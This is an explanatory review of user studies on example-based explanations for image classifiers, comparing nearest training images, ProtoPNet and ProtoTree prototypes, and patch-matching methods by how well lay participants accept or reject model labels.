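# User studies of image explanations: nearest training examples compared with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree prototypes

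## Nearest training images and learned image parts as explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as bird species or household objects. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a large set of labelled pictures, called training images, and then label new pictures without giving a reason. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reason. One way is to explain by example, showing the user training images, or parts of them, that resemble the new picture.

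A nearest-neighbour explanation shows whole training images. A part-prototype explanation shows small regions of training images, such as a bird's head or wing bar, that the classifier has learned to match against regions of new images. Designers of both hope that these images let people predict what the classifier will do, check its labels, and correct the wrong ones. Most experiments testing this use three collections of photographs. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. ImageNet holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from animals to everyday man-made objects. Stanford Dogs is a subset of ImageNet with 120 dog breeds, many of which lay people cannot tell apart.

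### From pixels to distances

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. These classifiers usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Comparing two pictures number by number is a poor way to recognise a bird, because nearly every number changes if the bird sits slightly further to the left. A neural network therefore converts the pixels into a more useful list of numbers through many rounds of multiplication and addition. Training sets the multipliers. The software runs a labelled picture through the network, measures how far the output is from the right label, adjusts every multiplier slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

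These networks are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small calculation at every position in the picture. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the last convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding 2,048 numbers. The numbers in a cell are the feature vector of one patch of the picture, though they also depend on the patch's surroundings. Averaging the 49 vectors, a step known as pooling, gives a single feature vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole picture. Training only makes pictures of the same category tend to have similar feature vectors, so the individual numbers need not have a meaning that a person could name, such as "red throat".

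A list of two numbers gives a point on a plane, and a list of 2,048 numbers gives a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, where the same formulas for similarity apply. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it depends on their directions but not their lengths. The vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a cosine distance of 0 because the second is double the first, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine distance of 0.4. A small distance means that the network responds to two pictures in nearly the same way, but a person may not see the likeness.

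### Whole images

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested a nearest-neighbour classifier with human participants. The classifier first computes a pooled feature vector for every training image. It then does the same for a new image, ranks the training images by their cosine distance from it, and keeps the 20 closest. The most common category among those 20 becomes the label, and its share of the 20 is the confidence score, so a species with 9 of the 20 images gets a confidence of 45%. The user sees the five closest images from that category, or fewer if it has fewer than five among the 20.

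On CUB, this simple procedure was almost as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same features, labelling 85.46% of test pictures correctly compared with 85.83% for the ResNet-50.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), an ordinary network, ResNet-34, chose the label first. The software then retrieved the three training images from the chosen category that were closest in the network's own feature space. Participants see much the same screen as with the voting classifier, where the displayed images are among those that decided the label. But the images retrieved for ResNet-34 played no part in its decision, so a critic can fairly object that they illustrate the label without being the reason for it.

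Both versions show only images from the predicted category, so a user never sees the species that came second, even if it lost by a single vote. Whole images also don't show which part of the picture mattered. In the 2022 study, the classifier labelled one ibex "parachute" because it stood against clouds and blue sky, which also appear in photographs of parachutes. The user will spot a mistake that obvious anyway, but with two similar sparrows, the user can't tell whether the plumage or the branch made the match.

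### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, did away with the averaging step. Their classifier, ProtoPNet, keeps the 49 cells of the grid apart and compares each of them with a set of learned feature vectors, the part-prototypes. For every prototype the network computes the squared Euclidean distance d² to each cell and turns it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

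Here ε is a tiny positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when d² is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, the one for the best-matching region of the image.

If the best match lies at d² = 0.5, the score is log(1.5/0.5), or 1.099 (with natural logarithms and ε small enough to ignore). If it lies at d² = 4, the score is log(5/4), or 0.223. The score rises steeply as d² approaches zero, reaching 4.6 at d² = 0.01. Suppose a toy classifier has two species and two prototypes for each. The best matches for the sparrow prototypes are at d² = 0.5 and 4, and those for the wren prototypes are both at 4. If each species' total is the sum of its prototypes' scores, the sparrow gets 1.099 + 0.223 = 1.322 and the wren gets 0.446. The softmax function, a standard last step, converts these totals into probabilities of about 71% and 29%.

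The real network multiplies each score by a weight before adding the scores. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely as little as possible on identifying a bird by ruling out other species.

Each prototype is a learned vector, which people can't view directly, so during training the software replaces it with the closest patch vector from a training image of the same species. To show the matching patch, the software computes how strongly each pixel of that image matches the prototype and draws a rectangle around the top 5% of pixels. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matches a prototypical head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matches a prototypical wing with a score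 of 4.392. The model weights these and the other scores and adds them to get the total for that species.

On CUB, ProtoPNet has 10 prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) describe a full explanation of one prediction in *HIVE*. It contains 10 prototypes with their source images, heatmaps of where each one matched, the raw similarity scores, and the weights. This explains the total score of only one species. To see why the other 199 scored lower, a user would have to go through their prototypes as well.

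### ProtoTree

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, aimed to reduce that number. ProtoTree uses the same kind of prototype, but the species share the prototypes, which are arranged in a binary decision tree. Each decision node holds one prototype. The network finds the image patch closest to it, at unsquared distance d, and computes exp(−d), a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the prototype is present. The image goes to the right branch with that weight and to the left branch with the remainder. Each leaf holds a set of probabilities for the 200 species. An image's weight at a leaf is the product of the weights along the path to it, and the prediction is the weighted average over all leaves.

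An average over hundreds of leaves is hard to follow, so after training Nauta and colleagues convert the soft tree to a hard one, which sends a picture right if exp(−d) exceeds 0.5 and left otherwise. This threshold corresponds to a distance d of about 0.69, so a patch at d = 0.71, where exp(−d) = 0.49, narrowly counts as absent. Despite such near misses, the hard tree gave the same label as the soft tree for 98.7% of the CUB test pictures, and its accuracy was 82.07%, compared with 82.20% for the soft tree.

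The ProtoTree for CUB starts with a height of 9 and therefore 511 decision nodes (2⁹ − 1). Pruning the many nodes that lead only to leaves favouring no species reduces the tree to about 202 prototypes, a tenth as many as ProtoPNet uses. An image passes through 3 to 9 decisions, 8.3 on average. Kim and colleagues, who tested the model with participants, report 511 nodes and up to 10 steps, presumably counting the leaf as a step.

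ProtoTree shows the user one path through the tree. Each step shows a prototype, the region of the picture closest to it, and whether the prototype was judged present or absent. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with a scarlet tanager, which the tree identifies by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. The tree thus counts absence as evidence, which ProtoPNet's designers had tried to avoid. Using absence this way makes the tree much smaller, but the user must sometimes agree that something is *not* in the picture.

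### What the parts leave unclear

Marked image parts can expose a bad reason for a classification that whole images cannot. One node of a ProtoTree separated the gray catbird from the black tern by the presence of a green leaf, because most terns in the training set had sky or water behind them. A user who sees the leaf patch can tell immediately that the node relies on the background.

However, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explanations can show users too much. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen found in preliminary tests that more than 10 prototypes, or an entire tree, overwhelmed lay users, and Kim and colleagues had to simplify both explanations before participants could use them. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 6.499, for example, has no unit or familiar maximum. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) list the scores' unclear meaning as an open problem in *This looks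 like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on prototype models. They also point out that a match does not show the user whether it was based on colour, shape or texture. When two red patches are matched, colour seems to be the reason, but the network may have responded to the outline.

The rectangle drawn around the active pixels can mislead. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) show a case in which the network responded to the background, but the rectangle also included part of the foreground. They outlined the active area instead.

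The classifiers behind the explanations also differ in accuracy. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares classifiers built on the same ResNet-50 and reports CUB accuracies of 85.46% for nearest neighbours, 82.20% for ProtoTree and 81.10% for ProtoPNet. The gaps are small, but they mean that people who use different explanations are not always judging the same predictions or mistakes.

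### Predicting, verifying and correcting

Researchers test people's ability to predict and to verify with three main tasks.

| Task | What the participant gets | What the participant answers | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | A picture and usually an explanation; the model's label stays hidden | Which label will the model give? | 50% with two labels, 25% with four |
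| Accept-or-reject | A picture, one predicted label and its explanation | Is the label right? | 50% |
| Four-option | A picture and explanations for four candidate classes | Which class is right? | 25% |

The studies use "distinction task" for different tasks. Kim and colleagues use it for the four-option task, and call a task in which participants judge a single prediction an "agreement task". The *PCNN* team uses "distinction task" for the accept-or-reject task.

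Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define forward prediction as simulating the model's output, whether or not it is correct. If the model labels a picture of a sparrow "wren", the correct response is "wren". But if a classifier is right 85% of the time, a bird expert can predict 85% of its outputs by naming the bird and ignoring the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, address this by using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so that naming the true category succeeds only half the time. They also warn that many explanations reveal the output. Five neighbours from the predicted species, for example, would reveal it to anyone who can name the species. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) hid the model's classification during the test because participants could otherwise have read off the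 answer.

In the accept-or-reject task, the mix of correct and incorrect predictions matters just as much. The 2022 study and *PCNN* each used 300 correct and 300 incorrect predictions per classifier, so accepting everything, rejecting everything and guessing at random all score about 50%. The 2021 study used 150 correct and 300 incorrect predictions, and half of the incorrect ones came from pictures altered to fool the network. Guessing at random still scores 50% there, but rejecting everything would score about 67%.

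An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of right predictions people accept and what share of wrong predictions they accept. The second share measures overreliance. Subtracting it from the first gives Youden's index, which is zero for anyone who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones, regardless of how often they accept predictions.

Suppose Ann accepts 90% of right predictions and 80% of wrong ones, while Ben accepts 60% and 30%. Ann's index is 10 points and Ben's is 30. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, accuracy is always 50% plus half the index, so Ann scores 55% and Ben 65%. If the model is instead right 85% of the time, as it would be in ordinary use on CUB, Ann scores 79.5% and Ben 61.5%, although Ben is much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Someone who accepted every prediction would score 85%.

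That last comparison, of team accuracy, is the most relevant to correcting a model's errors. Team accuracy is the accuracy of the final labels when a person and a model share or divide the work. In the 2022 study, the participant judges every prediction in one arrangement, while in the other the software accepts high-confidence labels automatically and passes the rest to the participant. Neither arrangement fully tests correction, because a participant who rejects "wren" does not have to name the bird. These studies count the rejection of a wrong label as a success, even though the picture is left without a label.

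In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) call a team's performance complementary when a person and a model together do better than either does alone. In an earlier experiment they cite, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so the team's performance was not complementary. Bansal and colleagues also caution against measuring forward prediction, or how well people guess the model's output, in place of team performance, because an explanation that helps people guess the output may not improve the decisions they make with it.

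## Accept-or-reject experiments with nearest training images

In 2021 Nguyen and colleagues used the accept-or-reject task to compare nearest training images with heatmaps, a popular explanation that colours the pixels that mattered most for the label. Later experiments added training images from rival classes or replaced the closest images with more typical ones.

### Nearest images and heatmaps

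Every participant in the 2021 study saw a picture, ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence in that label. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw the three closest training images from the predicted category. The other three groups each also saw a different kind of heatmap. GradCAM computes its heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, while Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. The third came from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in any picture without using the classifier. If people did as well with this heatmap as with the other two, the classifier's own heatmaps added little.

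Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person used only one display, practised on five questions with feedback, and then answered 40 more. Ten of the 40 were easy questions that checked attention. The team excluded anyone who missed any of these on ImageNet, or more than two on Stanford Dogs. This left 161 people for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, with 30 to 35 in each group.

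A third of the pictures in each dataset's pool were adversarial images. These are photographs with an added pattern that people barely notice but that makes the network mislabel them. Participants did not know which pictures were altered. The accuracies in the table cover all the pictures, while Youden's index covers only the unaltered ones, half of which the network had labelled correctly.

| Shown with the picture and label | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet index | Dogs accuracy | Dogs index |
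|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 46.4 | 61.71% | 16.9 |
| Score and GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 48.5 | 60.56% | 17.3 |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 47.0 | 56.67% | 11.5 |
| Score and conspicuous-object heatmap | 72.06% | 44.2 | 61.67% | 17.4 |
| Score and three nearest images | 76.08% | 52.6 | 57.20% | 12.6 |

On ImageNet, the group shown nearest images did better than the GradCAM and conspicuous-object groups, and the difference was statistically significant. The three heatmap groups did not differ reliably from one another, so the classifier's own heatmaps were not reliably more useful than one that ignored the classifier. Nearest images helped people both reject wrong labels and accept correct ones. When the network was wrong and unsure, people rejected 88.60% of its labels with nearest images and 78.64% with the score alone. When it was right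 but unsure, as with a partly hidden African hunting dog, they accepted 83.93% with nearest images and 75.51% with the score alone.

On dog images, people who saw the nearest training images did significantly worse than people who saw only the score, as did people who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps. When the dog pictures were unaltered, people with nearest images accepted right labels more often (79.56%, against 75.14% with the score alone), but their acceptance of wrong labels rose nearly twice as much, from 58.29% to 66.99%. On adversarial dog pictures, where every label was wrong, people rejected about 68% of the labels with the score alone and about 58% with nearest images, judging by the group averages.

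Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how each group would do on an ordinary mix of unaltered pictures, in which most labels are right. They compared the groups with software that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence passes a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the software decided correctly for 80.79% of pictures, people who saw only the confidence score for 84.79%, and people who saw nearest images for about four points more than the score-only group. On dogs, the software reached 81.14%, and every heatmap group was less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that heatmaps made the human-AI team less accurate on dogs than the AI alone. But the group that saw only the confidence score was also less accurate than the software, so part of the loss must come from letting lay people overrule the software on dog breeds.

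In this estimate, the nearest-image group did best on dogs, at 82.88%, although it had been among the worst on the study's own pool. This is because the network correctly labels about 71% of ordinary dog pictures with high confidence, and people with nearest images accepted 97.46% of these labels, compared with 86.67% for people with the score alone. Their readiness to accept labels raised their result in this estimate, but it had also led them to accept two thirds of the wrong labels.

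The study's baseline was also unusual, because before every question participants in all five groups read a short definition of the predicted category and saw three random training images from it. The network had labelled all of these images correctly with at least 90% confidence. The experiment therefore measured what the three closest images add for someone who has just seen three random ones. On dogs, their main effect was to make participants more likely to agree with the network.

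A follow-up on ImageNet tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who used nearest images averaged 76.67%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.00%. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but the score with nearest images almost matched that of the lay participants, so knowing how the method works seems to bring little advantage.

### Why the closest images mislead

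The nearest-neighbour search covers only the predicted category. It finds similar images when the predicted label is right, and often when it is wrong. The network usually picks a wrong category because the input resembles it in some way, and the search then selects the most similar images in that category. A larger category is more likely to contain a close match. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per category, while CUB has about 30 per species. Resemblance between the input and the images shown is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

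A set of conference slides by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, gives the example of a photograph of an elegant tern that a classifier labelled a Caspian tern. The five nearest Caspian terns all look like the bird in the photograph, so the user concludes that it is one. An elegant tern might look even more like it, but the display shows none. The display helps the user decide whether the bird *could* be a Caspian tern, which is easier than deciding whether it is one.

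People who know the other possible categories can make the missing comparison from memory. In one example from the 2021 study, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack. Many ImageNet categories differ this clearly. With dogs, however, the explanation often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog for a Gordon setter, and lay people could not tell the two apart.

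Participants' reports partly support this account. Those shown nearest images said they knew the category in 82% of the ImageNet trials but only 39% of the dog trials. However, within the dog experiment, they scored about the same on breeds they said they knew (56.35%) as on the rest (57.75%). Perhaps a person can know what a Gordon setter is without knowing which other breeds resemble it.

### Adding the rival species

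In *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours), Nguyen and colleagues compared two displays. One group of participants saw the five nearest images from the predicted species, the same kind of display as in the nearest-neighbour arm of the 2022 study. The other group saw the single nearest image from each of the classifier's five most probable species, the predicted one and four rivals. Both groups accepted or rejected only the top label.

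This classifier uses some of these images in its decision. ResNet-50 first gives every species a probability. A second network, the comparator, then compares the input with the nearest training image from each of the ten most probable species and scores, from 0 to 1, how likely each pair is to show the same species. Each species' final score is its probability multiplied by its comparator score. For the elegant tern, ResNet-50 gave "Caspian tern" 64% and "elegant tern" 31%, but the comparator scored them at 0.33 and 0.99. The products are about 21% and 31%, so the classifier correctly chooses "elegant tern".

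Such corrections raised accuracy on CUB from 85.83% to 88.59%. People who saw the five species were therefore looking at images used in the decision, unlike participants in the 2021 study. The images still do not explain how ResNet-50 produced its first ranking.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay people from their institution, 33 for the display with one species and 27 for the display with five. An appendix gives 35 and 25, but the numbers of trials fit 33 and 27. Each person judged 30 pictures, drawn at random from the study's evenly split pool of 600. The team did not screen for inattention, but it used data only from people who finished all 30.

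It is unclear how much participants knew about the model's confidence. According to the paper, the team hid the confidence scores for the classes, but the sample screens for both displays show the model's confidence in its top label, for instance 10% for a painted bunting. This should not favour either group, but a confidence as low as 10% encourages participants to reject the label whatever images come with it.

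| | Five images of the predicted species | One image from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 77.72% | 50.69% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Youden's index | 13.3 | 29.1 |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

When participants saw only the predicted species, their accuracy was barely above 50%, and they accepted more than three quarters of the model's mistakes. They accepted about half when the rival species were also shown. Overall accuracy was ten points higher with the rivals shown, a difference more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

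The ten-point gain slightly overstates the benefit. By chance, 53% of the predictions that the first group judged were wrong, compared with 50% for the second group, and a group that accepts nearly every prediction scores lower when more of them are wrong. If exactly half the predictions had been right for both groups, they would have scored 56.6% and 64.5%, a gain of about eight points.

A workshop version, *Probable-Class Nearest-Neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), describes human studies on Stanford Dogs as well as CUB. On dogs, according to the slides from Nguyen and colleagues, people's overall accuracy rose from 63.55% with images of the predicted breed to 69.21% with images from several probable breeds, and people again became better at spotting the model's mistakes. The gain is a little over half as large as on birds, but it is still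 useful support because dogs were the case where images of the predicted breed alone had done harm in 2021.

### Discrimination and doubt

In the CUB experiment, people who saw the rival species accepted fewer predictions, both right and wrong, so some of their improvement could have come from general suspicion. But indiscriminate doubt cannot raise Youden's index, which more than doubled, from 13.3 to 29.1 points. If the first group had randomly rejected some of the predictions they accepted, until they accepted only 79.78% of the right ones, they would have accepted 68.1% of the wrong ones, and their index would have fallen to 11.6.

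Doubt can also be selective, however. Suppose each person judges how well the bird fits the label and accepts the label if the fit is good enough. Someone who accepts almost everything can then raise their index just by demanding a better fit, because they reject the least convincing labels first. A higher index alone therefore doesn't show that they have become better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

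Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical model of yes-or-no judgements, can measure how well people distinguish right labels from wrong ones, independently of how strict they are. In its simplest form, it assumes that people's impressions of fit follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right labels and one for wrong ones. The distance between the peaks measures discrimination. The acceptance rates imply a distance of 0.58 standard deviations for the group that saw only the predicted species and 0.82 for the group that saw the rivals.

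The model also predicts how the first group would have done if they had been stricter but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. If they had accepted 79.78% of right labels, they would have accepted about 60% of wrong ones, for an index of about 20. By this estimate, roughly three fifths of the rise in the index came from better discrimination and the rest from a stricter standard. The split is approximate because the calculation treats each group as one average person.

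The group that saw the rivals rejected predictions more than twice as often as the other group, but its rejections were just as likely to be justified. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, about 71% of the rejections in each group would have been of wrong predictions.

Participants still accepted half of the wrong labels, and in most of those cases a picture of the right species was probably on the screen. ResNet-50's five most probable species include the true one for 97.48% of CUB test pictures, and for about 82% of the pictures it labels wrongly. Seeing the right species next to the wrong one is therefore often not enough for lay people to reject a wrong label when two species, such as two terns, differ only in the shape of the bill.

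But people who saw the rivals also rejected more of the correct labels, 20% compared with 9% in the other group. This loss would matter more in ordinary use, where the model is right far more than half the time. Nguyen and colleagues caution against reducing users' confidence so far that it harms decisions, especially urgent, high-stakes ones.

The second group differed from the first in two ways, because they saw rival species and also saw one image of the predicted species instead of five. Five similar images may be more persuasive than one. A third group, with a single image and no rivals, would have shown how much of the overreliance came from seeing five images.

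### Typical images instead of the closest

Even when an explanation includes images from rival classes, the software still picks the closest images within each class. This is arguably a drawback even when the label is right, because if every image matches the input in every detail, the user learns little about how the model would handle a slightly different picture.

*When more precision is worse* (2026) bases an experiment on this idea, in which participants judge whether an AI has correctly labelled railway scenes as dangerous or not dangerous. Each of the 128 items includes five images from the dataset that activate the AI similarly to the scene. All five images match the scene on some features, such as people being far from the tracks, but only two or three match it on others. An introductory video explains that too much similarity raises the question of whether the AI would also recognise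 other images. Participants therefore have to treat a very close resemblance as a possible warning, whereas people in the bird and dog experiments tended to take resemblance as a reason to accept.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, replaced the closest images with typical ones. They used handwritten digits in Kannada, a script of southern India, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. For each digit, their software first computes a median image by setting each pixel to the median value at that position across all training images of the digit. Ford and Keane call this whole image a class prototype, whereas the prototypes that ProtoPNet learns represent parts of images.

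The software also identifies up to seven regions that matter most for recognising the digit. To find them it uses two existing methods that hide or neutralise parts of an image and measure how the model's prediction changes. It then gives each training image of the predicted digit a score:

loss(N) = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N is the training image, P is the median image, Mᵢ is a mask that equals 1 inside region i and 0 outside it, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss is the squared difference between the training image and the median image, computed only inside the important regions. The user sees the three training images with the lowest loss.

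The new picture affects the choice only through the predicted label and any shortlist of neighbours the software makes beforehand, because it does not appear in this formula. The result illustrates the predicted digit more than it shows why the model predicted it. In a check on 100 test pictures, the typical images were on average further from the input than the closest images (a distance of 6.87 compared with 4.92) and nearer to the median image (4.14 compared with 5.55).

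Ford and Keane recruited 98 native English speakers through Prolific and randomly assigned them to see either closest or typical images. The study used six digits that the model often confuses. Each participant judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, with three training images of the predicted digit beside each one. Participants rated how correct they thought each prediction was on a five-point scale, rather than answering yes or no.

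People who saw typical images rated wrong predictions at 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for those who saw the closest images. The two groups rated right predictions almost identically, at 4.33 and 4.35. The gap between right and wrong predictions was therefore 1.84 points with typical images and 1.52 with the closest ones. Typical images helped people discriminate between right and wrong predictions, whereas the rival species on CUB made people more doubtful in general.

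Participants did modestly better with typical images than with the closest ones. They judged 70% of the predictions correctly instead of 65%, and misjudged 17% instead of 21%. The remainder presumably received the middle rating. Participants were also quicker with typical images, taking 12.93 seconds per prediction instead of 15.68.

A likely reason is that typical images make a mismatch easier to see. When a model misclassifies a badly written digit, the closest training images of the wrong digit may be badly written in the same way. Well-formed examples show the stroke or gap that the input lacks. The dog results from 2021 are consistent with this. The group with only the confidence score had already seen three random, confidently recognised images of the predicted breed, and it did better than the group that also saw the three closest images.

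Kannada digits are an easy case for this method, as Ford and Keane acknowledge, because the images are clean and centred. Birds in photographs face different directions, perch or fly, and fill different amounts of the frame. A pixel-by-pixel median of these photographs would be blurry, so the method would need another way to define a typical bird before anyone could test it on CUB.

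## Experiments that mark matching patches, and human-AI team accuracy

In a 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare images patch by patch. Both show the user whole training images, with boxes around the patches that made them match the new picture. The user sees complete photographs, as with nearest neighbours, and also which parts counted, as with part-prototypes. However, these classifiers pick new patches for each pair of images, whereas a prototype stays the same for every new picture.

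### From 50 neighbours to five pairs of patches

Both classifiers start with the 50 training images that the nearest-neighbour classifier ranks closest. They then compare the new picture with each of these images, using the 7 by 7 grid of patch vectors for each. Two grids form 2,401 possible pairs of patches, but the classifiers use only five pairs per training image and re-rank the images by the total similarity of those pairs. The top 20 images then vote on the label, as in the nearest-neighbour classifier.

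EMD-Corr finds its pairs with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. Each patch of the new picture holds some earth, and each patch of the training image has room for some. The amounts are larger for patches that strongly resemble the other image. The software looks for the cheapest way to move all the earth:

EMD = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

fᵢⱼ is the amount that moves from patch i of the new picture to patch j of the training image, and cᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between the two patches.

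Suppose each image has only two patches, a head and a wing. The new image has a weight of 0.6 on the head and 0.4 on the wing, and the training image has 0.5 on each. The distance is 0.1 between the two heads, 0.2 between the two wings, and 0.8 between a head and a wing. The smallest total of weight times distance comes from moving 0.5 from head to head, 0.4 from wing to wing, and the remaining 0.1 from head to wing, which gives 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.21. With real images, EMD-Corr keeps the five pairs of patches that have the most weight moved between them.

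The earth mover's distance does not depend on where a patch lies, so it may pair a brown back with a brown wing. CHM-Corr uses a separate network, CHMNet, to find corresponding points in two images, partly from how the points are arranged. CHM-Corr then keeps the five pairs with the highest cosine similarity.

The user sees up to five training images from the predicted category, with matching patches boxed in the same colour. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen published code with the study, named *visual correspondence XAI*. In one of its examples, one colour marks the birds' faces and another their necks.

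Comparing patches slightly reduced accuracy on CUB, where EMD-Corr labelled 84.98% of the test pictures correctly and CHM-Corr 83.27%, compared with 85.46% for plain nearest neighbours. Comparing patches can help when the background is misleading, as with the ibex labelled "parachute", because the classifier can ignore the sky.

### Six groups and an entry test

The experiment used the accept-or-reject task, and all participants saw the classifier's confidence in its label. One group judged ResNet-50's labels with no explanation. Three more groups each judged the labels of one other classifier (nearest-neighbour, EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr) and saw that classifier's explanation. The last two groups judged labels from EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr respectively, and saw the training images the classifier had selected without the boxes. These two groups make it possible to separate the effect of the boxes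 from the effect of choosing different training images.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay native English speakers through Prolific. After five practice examples, each person took an entry test of 10 questions for ImageNet or 5 for CUB, and had to answer every question correctly to go on to the 30 test questions. Before each question, participants saw three images and a one-sentence definition of the predicted category for ImageNet, or six images of it for CUB. The group without explanations therefore also had examples to compare with the picture.

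Someone guessing at random would pass the ImageNet entry test about once in a thousand attempts and the CUB test once in 32. Someone who judges 65% of bird labels correctly, roughly the average in the main experiment, would pass the CUB test about 12% of the time if its questions were equally hard. The CUB test therefore probably favoured people who were better than average at the task, as well as those who were paying attention.

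After the team removed six ImageNet participants who scored 55% or less, 354 people remained for ImageNet and 355 for CUB. Each group had 57 to 60 people, about twice as many as in the 2021 study.

| Classifier and display | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 78.87% | 67.64% |
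| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 77.23% | 69.72% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.56% | 65.72% |

### Boxes helped with birds

On CUB, both groups that saw boxes did significantly better than each of the four groups that did not. The nearest-neighbour group did about as well as the group with no explanation, and the 0.75-point difference is smaller than its standard error.

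Showing the boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 points for CHM-Corr. This is the study's best evidence that an explanation itself changed people's decisions, because people with and without boxes judged labels from the same classifier. Without the boxes, people did no better with training images chosen by patch comparison than with ordinary nearest neighbours.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr may have succeeded. One is that the training images they show are more varied than the nearest neighbours, which gives users more evidence against a wrong label. But people who saw the same varied images without boxes didn't benefit, so variety alone can't be enough. The other is that some boxes fall on background or other uninformative patches, which makes users trust the label less. This second explanation fits the results better, though the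 study did not test it separately.

In one case, both the nearest-neighbour classifier and CHM-Corr labelled a *Sayornis*, a small flycatcher, as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who judged it with nearest neighbours accepted the label, and all three who judged it with CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it. The groups' acceptance and rejection rates show the same tendency:

| CUB display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Youden's index |
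|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.87% | 41.22% | 31.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.22% | 29.5 |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 84.94% | 50.3% | 35.3 |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 85.99% | 53.45% | 39.4 |

(The 96.3% and 50.3% follow from the groups' overall accuracy, since half of the labels were wrong.)

The nearest-neighbour group accepted 66.78% of the wrong labels, so overreliance was worse than with no explanation, where people accepted 58.78%. In the introduction to *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues cite the 2022 study as showing that people accepted 81.5% of wrong labels on CUB. That figure seems to be the acceptance rate for *all* labels, right and wrong together. The nearest-neighbour group rejected 18.47% of all labels and so accepted 81.53%.

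The boxes also led people to reject more correct labels, about 14% with CHM-Corr compared with 10% with no explanation. Many of these mistakes occurred when something in the picture hid a distinguishing feature, such as the stripes on a field sparrow's belly.

### Better judgement or more doubt?

The nearest-neighbour group rejected few labels, but about 90% of its rejections were correct, compared with 79% for the CHM-Corr group and 80% for the group with no explanation. The nearest-neighbour group may have been able to tell right labels from wrong ones quite well but accepted too many.

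Signal detection theory supports this reading. The estimated distance between people's impressions of right and wrong labels is 1.35 standard deviations with nearest neighbours, 1.17 with CHM-Corr and 1.05 with no explanation. By this measure, CHM-Corr users told right labels from wrong ones slightly better than people without an explanation, but no better than nearest-neighbour users. They were more accurate than nearest-neighbour users because they were stricter about accepting labels. These estimates are fragile because the three groups judged different classifiers, and because the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of impressions when a group accepts 96% of right labels.

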